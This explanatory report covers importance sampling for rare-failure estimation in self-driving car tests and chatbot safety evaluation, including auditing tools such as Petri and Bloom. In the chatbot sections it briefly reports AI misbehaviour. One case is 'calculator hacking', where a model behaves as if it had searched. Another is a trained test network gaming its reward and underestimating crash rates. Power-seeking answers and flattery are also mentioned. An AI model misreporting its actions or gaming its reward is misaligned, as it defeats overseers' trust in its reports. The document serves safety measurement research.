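Runs without the event have $y_j = 0$ and drop out of the average. The next batch contains more events, so the next average is more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues ran this search for crashes and for conflicts, in which the tested car comes within 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper. For conflicts, the search produced a $q$ with many more small gaps and almost unchanged times to collision. For crashes, it produced a $q$ with many more short times to collision and almost unchanged gaps, because the tested car's emergency brake responds to the time to collision.

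That car was a simple model, closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi. It had adaptive cruise control, set to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, and an emergency brake modelled on the one in a 2011 Volvo V60. The researchers cautioned that their approximation might not represent the brakes of production cars well.

| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Driving in the weighted test | Ratio |
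|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

All these distances are for a margin of 20% at 80% confidence. From the ratios, Zhao and colleagues conclude that 1,000 simulated miles contain challenges that a car would need 2 to 20 million real miles to meet.

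Only part of the gain comes from the weighting. For conflicts, the weighted test needed 364 simulated cut-ins and ordinary sampling needed 5,900, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the uneventful driving between cut-ins. The recorded cars met a closing cut-in only once every 7.64 miles, while each simulation covers a few seconds. Any simulation that starts at the cut-in has this advantage, even without weights. The weighting helps more for rarer events, such as crashes.

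Crashes come from the tail of the base distribution, so the fit matters most there. A single curve fitted to all the lane changes mainly follows the ordinary ones and can be far off in the tail. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) therefore divides the range of each variable into pieces and fits a separate curve to each. Estimating the crash probability took 7,840 runs on average with this piecewise mixture model, 12,320 with single curves and 55 million with ordinary sampling. The two weighted tests gave similar estimates, so in this case the better fit mostly saved time.

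### Long drives among many vehicles

In the cut-in model, the program draws the other car's behaviour once, at the moment of the lane change. When one car follows another, the driver ahead can brake or accelerate at any time, so the program has to draw again at every time step. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) shifted the lead car's acceleration at each step and reported tests 300 to 100,000 times shorter. The weight of such a run is the product of the weights of all its steps, and it becomes unstable as the number of steps and vehicles grows.

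To see why, suppose each altered manoeuvre multiplies the weight by either 1.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but after $k$ manoeuvres the variance is $1.04^k - 1$. On a busy simulated highway, the vehicles nearest the tested car may make about 381 manoeuvres per mile. If all of them were altered, the variance would be about 3 million after one mile. A typical run would have a weight of about 0.0004, and the estimate would depend on a few runs with enormous weights that a test of realistic size would probably miss.

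The 381 manoeuvres per mile come from Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They use a general result on this instability, by which the variance of a single run is at least

$$R^2\left(e^{D}-1\right),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the chosen $q$ differs from the ideal one. If the tester alters everything, $D$ grows in proportion to the number of vehicles times the number of time steps, and the variance grows exponentially.

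Their solution was to alter only the few manoeuvres that matter. This is possible because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. In each simulated second, the program goes through every manoeuvre open to each vehicle around the tested car, namely a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. For each manoeuvre, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would do this by the probability that a crash would follow. It then adds up these products for each vehicle, and the vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second if its total is above a threshold. With probability $\varepsilon$ the adversary's move comes from recorded human behaviour, and otherwise from a distribution that favours dangerous moves. All other vehicles behave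 as in the recordings, so they don't affect the weight.

Including some ordinary behaviour guarantees that $q$ covers everything $p$ allows. It also prevents one altered manoeuvre from multiplying the weight by more than $1/\varepsilon$, which is 2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Feng and colleagues altered about 6.5 manoeuvres per mile for one of their cars. In the example with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, altering that few reduces the variance after a mile from 3 million to 0.3.

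They tried this on two simulated cars in runs of 400 metres, aiming for a margin of error of 30%. For a car that followed standard traffic models, they needed 87,400 runs. Ordinary sampling needed 43.9 million, about 500 times as many. For a car trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, they needed 23,200 runs. Ordinary sampling needed 141 million, about 6,000 times as many. For this second car, the weighted rates of five types of crash agreed with the rates from ordinary sampling within the margin.

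The tester needs a model of the tested car to predict which moves would lead to a crash, but usually can't access the car's software. Feng and colleagues used standard traffic models instead. If the model predicts the car's behavior poorly, the program alters the wrong moments and the test takes longer, but the weights still correct for the changes.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that learns $q$ by updating it after every step. A lower limit on $q$ keeps each step's weight within bounds. In a small grid world where the tested agent failed in about four of 1,000 attempts, the program needed 552 runs on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling.

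### Training traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that sets the probability of a dangerous move at each critical moment. They derived the reward from the variance formula. A run without a crash has a reward of zero, and a run with a crash receives a penalty that increases with the run's weight, so maximising the reward reduces the variance of the estimated crash rate.

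Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at such tasks because crashes are rare. At most moments, nothing the surrounding vehicles do will change the probability of a crash, and the random variation from these moments obscures the little information that the others provide. Dense reinforcement learning removes such moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones as if they were consecutive. Feng and colleagues proved that this reduces the noise in the training signal without changing its average. They compared the two methods on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The dense method learned the task after discarding 99.3% of the time steps, while the ordinary method made no progress with all the data.

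They also found that when they trained the network on runs it had generated itself, it could get a better reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by generating all the training runs with a fixed rule, under which the adversary made its dangerous move 1% of the time.

The abstract gives the speed-up as 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the two ends come from different kinds of experiment. In highway simulations of trips between 400 metres and 25 kilometres, the speed-up was between 940 and 2,300. At a simulated German roundabout it was 2,370. The 100,000 figure comes from two test tracks in Michigan, where a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared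 with 25 million and 21 million for ordinary sampling. They simplified the traffic model for these tests because even the accelerated test would otherwise have taken around 10,000 laps, a lot for a university group. A speed-up of one or two thousand is therefore a better guide for traffic modelled closely on recordings.

Another result may matter more to developers who keep changing their software. The researchers tested a second simulated car in the same traffic without retraining the network, and the test was still about 1,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. If this holds for successive versions of one car, a developer could train the dangerous traffic once and use it for many releases.

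### Searching for failures without a rate

Falsification methods look for situations in which the car fails and don't try to measure how often it fails. One of them, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to find likely sequences of events that end in a collision. A program adds disturbances to the simulation, such as errors in the measured position of another vehicle. It gets a higher score for more probable disturbances and a penalty if the run ends without a collision, though the penalty is smaller if the vehicles came close.

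For years researchers had tried such searches mainly on simple academic driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In each run, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the testing program distorted the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. When the distortions were random, the truck never crashed in 2,000 runs. The first method, adaptive stress testing, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs after training. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly generates distortions, keeps the most dangerous 30%, and retrains on those. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from more probable distortions. In four of the nine, the truck could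 not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

Neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 indicates how often the truck would crash on a road, because both depend on how hard the program searched for crashes. The 2,000 clean runs are a little more informative. By the rule of three, they rule out rates above about one in 667 cut-ins, if the random distortions are realistic. But Warner and colleagues chose a distribution meant as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors, so even a correctly weighted rate would describe a truck whose sensors are only just good enough.

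The searches do provide information that engineers can use for repairs. Warner and colleagues grouped the distortions that caused collisions into a few typical patterns, and could also see which moments before a collision mattered most. The trained program still worked when they moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, causing a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. But the failures that adaptive stress testing found tended to follow a single pattern, so an engineer could fix that one and miss others.

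In *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) also objected that adaptive stress testing of a pedestrian crossing can produce simulated people who move in jerky, unrealistic ways, because nothing constrains the variations. Their program instead searches for the riskiest combination of a few parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. This makes the scenarios more realistic, but still doesn't give a failure rate. Zhao, Peng and colleagues had already pointed out that worst-case tests may be an unfair way to compare designs, because they don't measure how often failures happen. A car with a severe but nearly impossible failure could look worse than a car with a less severe failure that happens every week.

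### When the estimate is wrong

The weights correct for the difference between $q$ and $p$, but they can't correct for an error in $p$. If tight cut-ins in the earlier example were really twice as common as the recordings suggest, the estimate would settle at half the true crash rate, and more runs would only make the wrong number look more precise. Feng, Yan and colleagues used recordings from highways in daylight and dry weather, at speeds of about 45 to 90 miles per hour, so their results can't be extended to a wet city street. Human drivers may also treat a driverless car differently from the human-driven cars that made the recordings.

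A tester who later gets better traffic data can recalculate the weights for the stored runs instead of repeating the simulations, because $p$ affects the estimate only through the weights. This works as long as $q$ produced enough of the situations that turned out to be more common.

A harder problem is a kind of failure that $q$ almost never produces. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, showed that such an omission can go unnoticed. Their example has one variable that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with failures at both ends. If failures occur above 4 and below −3, the true failure probability is about 1.4 in 1,000. Suppose the tester knows only about the failures above 4 and centres $q$ there. A value below −3 then comes up only about once in 780 billion runs, so in practice the estimate settles near 3 in 100,000,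 about 44 times too low. The formal condition is still satisfied, because $q$ is nowhere zero. The results are also consistent across runs, so the usual statistical checks don't reveal the error. On the road, this could happen to a tester who concentrates on cut-ins when most crashes come from hard braking by the car ahead.

The cross-entropy method is vulnerable to this because it learns only from failures it has already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a mathematical test case with three separate failure regions. A version with a light-tailed $q$, which gives extreme values almost no probability, missed the third region and produced biased estimates. The paper proposes a heavy-tailed $q$, which continues to sample regions far from the failures already found. Feng and colleagues' mixture with ordinary behaviour offers similar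 protection, but it finds an overlooked kind of failure no faster than ordinary sampling would.

Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the exact rate. They first train a neural network on a batch of test runs to separate failures from safe outcomes. They then move the network's boundary outwards until the region it marks as dangerous contains every possible failure, along with some safe situations. The program finds the most probable point in this region, sets aside the part of the region that this point accounts for, and repeats the search in what is left. The final $q$ is a mixture of bell curves, one around each of these points, so it samples every part of the region. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the bound is higher than necessary, but still valid.

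The guarantee that no failure lies outside the region assumes that making a failing situation more extreme in any variable never makes it safe. This is plausible for a gap and a closing speed, but less so for a car that can swerve, since a slightly earlier threat might lead it to choose a different and safer manoeuvre. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) also states that the tester must know the distribution of the inputs, so its certificate protects against a bad $q$ but not against a bad $p$. Similarly, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives limits on the estimation error that hold for a finite number of runs, but these limits cover random sampling error, not mistakes in the traffic model.

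The simulator can also be wrong about how the car behaves, which would make $f$ wrong for the real car. Feng, Yan and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated traffic didn't test perception, for example in bad weather. The 2023 track tests addressed part of this problem by using a car with real brakes and steering, but the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so its cameras and laser sensors didn't have to detect them.

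Zhao's and Feng's teams each checked their weighted estimates against ordinary sampling in the same simulated traffic, and the results agreed. This confirms that the weighting works, but the weighted and ordinary estimates share a traffic model and a simulated car, so any error in those would affect both equally. An independent check would compare the prediction with crashes on real roads. RAND's figures showed that no fleet had driven far enough for that in 2016, but Waymo's has by now, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

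## Importance sampling of users and histories

Engineers can weight dangerous traffic because they have recordings that show how often it occurs. To do the same, a chatbot tester has to know how often each kind of user appears with each kind of history. The weighting is simple arithmetic if the tester divides users into a few groups of known size. It gets harder when the test also changes what people say, and harder still when it changes the wording of whole texts.

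### Two groups of users

Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's users have severe kidney disease. The chatbot gives them a harmful answer in one conversation in 100, but does so in only one in 10 million conversations with everyone else. If all users talk to it equally often, the overall failure rate is

$$0.001\times\frac{1}{100}+0.999\times\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The tester runs 10,000 conversations, half of them with kidney patients. Each conversation with a patient has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of about 2. About 50 of the 5,000 conversations with patients should fail, and almost certainly none of the others. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 28% of the estimate. A plain random sample would need about 5 million conversations to produce 50 failures.

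These weights are easy to calculate because they depend only on the size of each group, not on how likely anyone is to type a particular sentence. But the test provides little evidence about the other 99.9% of users. The 5,000 conversations with them have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a failure. If a failure does occur, its weight of 2 adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, making it about 21 times as high. The variance formula includes this possibility, and by that measure the 10,000 conversations give an estimate only as precise as about 460,000 plain ones would.

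If no failure occurs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 in 10,000 for the failure rate in the large group. A rate that high would make the true overall rate about sixty times the estimate. The tester would need about 300,000 conversations from the large group, all without a failure, to show that it adds no more to the overall rate than the patients do. Supporting the assumed rate of one in 10 million would take 30 million such conversations.

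A group the tester overlooked is hard to detect for the same reason. People who take lithium are also at risk from ibuprofen, which can raise their blood lithium level. Suppose they make up another 0.1% of users and also get a harmful answer once in 100 conversations, but the tester has counted them among everyone else. The true failure rate is then about twice the estimate. The 5,000 conversations with the large group would include about five with people on lithium, and there is about a 95% chance that none of those five would produce a harmful answer.

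As with traffic, an error in the base distribution carries over into the estimate. If kidney patients are really 0.2% of users, the true rate is about 2 in 100,000. The rate is also that high if they are 0.1% of users but talk to the chatbot twice as often as other people, which is plausible for people with a chronic illness. National health statistics could supply the share of kidney patients but not how often they talk to the chatbot.

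### Public conversation sets

In Ann Arbor, sensors measured the gap and closing speed of the recorded cut-ins, but chat logs record what people typed, which may not include the fact that makes an answer dangerous.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, one of the main public sets of chatbot conversations, by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. It contains a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns, along with each user's country, state and hashed IP address (a scrambled code for the internet connection). The conversations cover many languages and a wide range of toxic requests. But people who agree to publish their conversations may leave out the private matters that bear most on their safety.

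The set also contains little history. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the hashed addresses in a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, to link conversations that may involve the same person. After some cleaning, 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses remained, so at least 62% of the addresses had only one conversation. Several people can share an address and one person can use several, and the paper treats its results about individual users cautiously. The later data also had huge spikes in activity, so the paper analysed only conversations from before September 2024 to exclude most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

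The other large dataset, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), comes from a website where people try out chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. The English conversations average only 1.9 user messages. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the dataset covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses, but has less information about users than WildChat does.

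The weights depend on which set the tester uses. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both sets, revealed a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A tester who took the share of chemistry questions from one set would weight failures on those questions differently from a tester who used the other.

Developers have far more conversations but must protect their users' privacy. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as the user's request, and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar conversations, drops groups below a minimum size (for example, 50 conversations), and has another model check the summaries for personal information.

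This can show what people commonly ask for, but it removes the small groups that importance sampling is meant to cover. If 0.1% of a million conversations come from kidney patients and one in 50 of those is about painkillers, there are only 20 such conversations, too few to form their own group. Lowering the threshold would carry its own risk, as *Clio* warns that even aggregated data could reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying any individual.

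### Tests on a developer's own traffic

A developer can also use real conversations directly as test inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything said up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the messages are a random sample of real use, every reply has the same weight, and the share of bad replies directly forecasts the failure rate.

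The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three of the releases, they compared their forecasts with the rates measured after release and found a close correlation (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. For replies that encourage emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 and the measured rate was 32.1.

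Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it worked about as well as the simulation. But the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues also separated the error from using conversations with an older model's users from the error caused by differences between the test system and the live product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

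This is good evidence that old conversations can stand in for new ones for estimating an overall rate, but weaker evidence about particular users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which someone with an embarrassing medical question might well choose. They also removed identifying information and reported only overall rates.

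A plain sample of a million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a weighted sample of real traffic instead.

Outsiders can run the same test on WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the results with rates in ChatGPT. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat mostly lacks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. WildChat is therefore a usable base distribution for common failures in short chats,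 but a poor one for harms that depend on a long history.

### Simulated users and the choices they make

Since real logs contain few long histories from rare groups, testers often turn to simulated users. The weight then has to cover everything such a user does. Let $g$ be the user's group, $u_t$ the user's message at turn $t$ and $h_t$ everything before it. The weight of a conversation is

$$\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}\prod_t \frac{p(u_t\mid h_t)}{q(u_t\mid h_t)}.$$

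The chatbot's replies don't appear here because the tested chatbot writes them the same way it would in real use. The first ratio is the easy one from the two-group example. In the others, $q$ is the probability that the simulator writes a particular message, which a tester with access to the model can calculate. But $p$ is the probability that a real person in the same position would write it, and nobody has a formula for that.

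Most testers avoid the problem by assuming that simulated users behave like real ones, which sets all these ratios to 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes handling longer conversations this way, with a simulator that approximates real users. The estimated failure rate then includes any error caused by differences between the simulator and real users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop customer-service tasks, in which a simulated customer normally talks to an AI agent. They then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched these people. The score averages four aspects of behaviour (communication style, how users share information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors) with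 agreement on task outcomes and on ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. On communication style alone, people scored 87.4 and GPT-5.1 scored 47.3.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their information at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas real people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also cites a growing body of work in which simulated users are predictable, cooperative and well-structured. The gap may also differ between groups of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional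 Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that tests with simulated users obscure demographic disparities.

Even the human comparison has a weakness, because the participants were paid to follow written instructions about an imaginary customer, and a person worried about her own health may behave differently from them.

Simulated users' habit of giving all information at the start may matter most for safety. Suppose 30% of real kidney patients mention their disease when they ask about ibuprofen, but 95% of simulated ones do, because it is in their instructions. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 5% of those who don't mention it and to none of those who do, the true failure rate for patients is 3.5%. The simulated rate would be 0.25%, one-fourteenth of the true rate.

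The tester could fix this by telling half of the simulated patients not to mention the disease. Conversations with those patients would have a weight of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and the others a weight of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. This works because the tester weights one important choice and ignores the exact wording. However, the tester needs the 30% figure and can't get it from chat logs, because a patient who never mentions the disease looks the same there as a user who doesn't have it. The tester would have to ask patients about their health separately and compare their answers with what they typed.

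### Rare outputs and the weights of whole texts

Weighting the exact wording leads to the same instability as weighting every manoeuvre on a highway. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token multiplies the text's weight by another ratio. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even modest differences per token can build up.

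Researchers have made the method work in restricted settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They generated short inputs from eight distributions, such as random English words, with every token independent of the others, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured in about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no cases of a given target token.

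Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling. One calculated how much each input token pushed the model towards the target and sampled the more effective tokens more often. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs close to producing the target. Two further methods fitted a curve to values inside the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolated into the tail, so neither needed a failing input. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Of those two methods, the first did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, which they attribute to more complex interactions between tokens.

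They could calculate the weights exactly because they had written the input distributions themselves. Even so, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest targets the search often finds no triggering input and so returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative works on values inside the model and approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) is closer to the driving tests. It varies the parameters of test questions, uses the cross-entropy method to find the values at which a model tends to fail, and mixes in the original distribution to keep the weights bounded.

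Other researchers keep the user's message fixed and change the distribution of the replies. They can calculate a reply's probability under both the original and the changed distribution, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations towards those it has on harmful text. They sampled replies from this version and weighted them to match the original model's probabilities. To keep the weights stable, they could mix the two versions or use the unsafe one only for the first part of a reply, much as Feng and colleagues altered only a few manoeuvres. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

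The same experiments show how much the wording of a question matters. Another model reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the chatbot. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for one of the rewordings it was 19%. A tester who writes a single ibuprofen question for each group of users could therefore get a badly misleading rate for the whole group.

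Later methods reach rarer events:

- Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty if the copy moves too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of events in two small models. For events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in their most verifiable tests, though estimates from 128 samples could still be off by a factor of about 16.
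- Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training and push it in the opposite direction until failures are common. They then calculate back to the original rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Weighting alone sometimes missed badly when failures could take several forms.
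- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically move their computing budget to unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure, so they don't need a separate test distribution.

These methods for replies all estimate $f(x)$, the probability of failure for one input. A developer could use them to estimate how often a particular kidney patient with a particular history would get a dangerous answer, and would need far fewer replies than with plain sampling. To get the overall rate $R$, the developer would still have to choose the patients, histories and wordings and know how common they are.

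### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict rare behaviours without using importance weights. They take a small random sample of queries and measure each one's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger sample.

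The prediction relies on a regularity in these extreme values. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 about $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

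Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, they gave a model 100,000 different instructions about its role and personality and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points.

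*Estimating Tail Risks* combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling. It could reliably approximate the worst cases among 70% of its reworded requests using estimates for the other 30%.

Such forecasts assume that the small sample and later use come from the same distribution and that risk rises smoothly towards the worst cases. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes. The second assumption fails in the two-group example. A random sample of 1,000 users has a 37% chance of containing no kidney patients. The ten highest elicitation probabilities would then all be one in 10 million, and a line through them would predict the same value for a million users. The method is better suited to risks that vary gradually between queries than to a danger that depends on a single fact about the user.

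### Automated auditing tools

Developers also use language models to search for failures. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model simulates the user and the surrounding software, talks to the model being tested, and tries to bring out a certain kind of behaviour. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation. Each audit starts from a written instruction about what to look for. Version 2.0 came with 181 of these instructions (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026), 70 of them new (Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, 2026).

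That makes Petri good for finding failures, like the adaptive stress tests for self-driving trucks, but its results don't give a failure rate. The starting instructions aren't a sample of real use, and the auditor steers conversations towards failures and can retry until it gets one. To correct for this, a tester would need the probability that real users would produce the same conversation, which is the missing $p$ described earlier.

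*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a related tool that does report frequencies. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to test for it, then measures how often and how severely it occurs. If a model flatters the user in 20% of these scenarios, that is the rate among scenarios Bloom wrote to test for flattery. This rate is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but it can't be converted into a rate per real conversation. The rate can also change even if the tested model stays the same. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that which behaviours an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

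Some researchers now start audits from real conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this with public transcripts of coding sessions, because scenarios an auditor invents from scratch can be contrived, inconsistent or recognizable as tests. If a tester drew the transcripts at random from real use, the starting points would have known weights, but anything the auditor added afterwards would not.

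Comparisons between models may be more robust than the rates themselves. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any problem in their replies to WildChat messages. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest two possible explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary replies may reveal something about behaviour in high-stakes situations, or common faults such as made-up facts may largely determine Petri's overall score.

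## How scenario libraries for driving are built and used

To tell whether a new version of their driving software is better than the last one, developers have to run both through the same situations. They keep these situations in a scenario library, an organised, reusable collection. Testers don't have to wait for another car to cut in dangerously, because a simulator can produce the cut-in on demand and repeat it after every change to the software.

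### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, pointed out that people at different stages of development need contradictory things from a scenario. Experts looking for hazards have to discuss the scenario in ordinary language, while a simulator needs exact numbers in a machine-readable format. The paper therefore proposed three levels of detail, with engineers converting each scenario from one level to the next as development proceeds.

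A functional scenario describes events in words. For the cut-in, it could read: "On a straight two-lane motorway, the automated car drives in the right lane, and a slower car moves from the left lane into the space ahead of it." The words come from a fixed vocabulary, so an engineer can create new scenarios by replacing terms, such as "car" with "truck" or "straight" with "curved".

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges. The automated car might drive at 25 to 35 m/s and the other car up to 15 m/s slower, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres between them and a lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds. The engineer can also give each parameter a probability distribution and add conditions that link parameters. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes.

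A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter. Suppose the automated car drives at 30 m/s, the other car drives at 22 m/s, and the gap is 15 metres. With the one-second delay and the braking rate of 5 m/s² used earlier, the automated car closes 14.4 metres before the speeds match and avoids contact by 60 centimetres. With a gap of 14 metres, it would crash. The logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. A tester who tries only gaps of 20, 40 and 60 metres at this closing speed would miss the crash.

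A tester turns a concrete scenario into a test case by adding pass/fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. The cut-in at 15 metres passes if the criterion is "no contact" but fails if the car must stay at least two metres away.

### Six layers of description

Speeds and gaps leave out much that could affect the outcome, such as a wet road or a lane closed for roadworks. PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation, introduced a six-layer model for describing the surroundings systematically. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) refined the model and extended it to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

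| Layer | What it contains | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Roads, markings, permanent signs and traffic lights | Two straight lanes with a dashed line between them |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps | A guardrail on the right |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | Cones closing the left lane 200 metres ahead |
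| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals and their movements | The two cars and the lane change |
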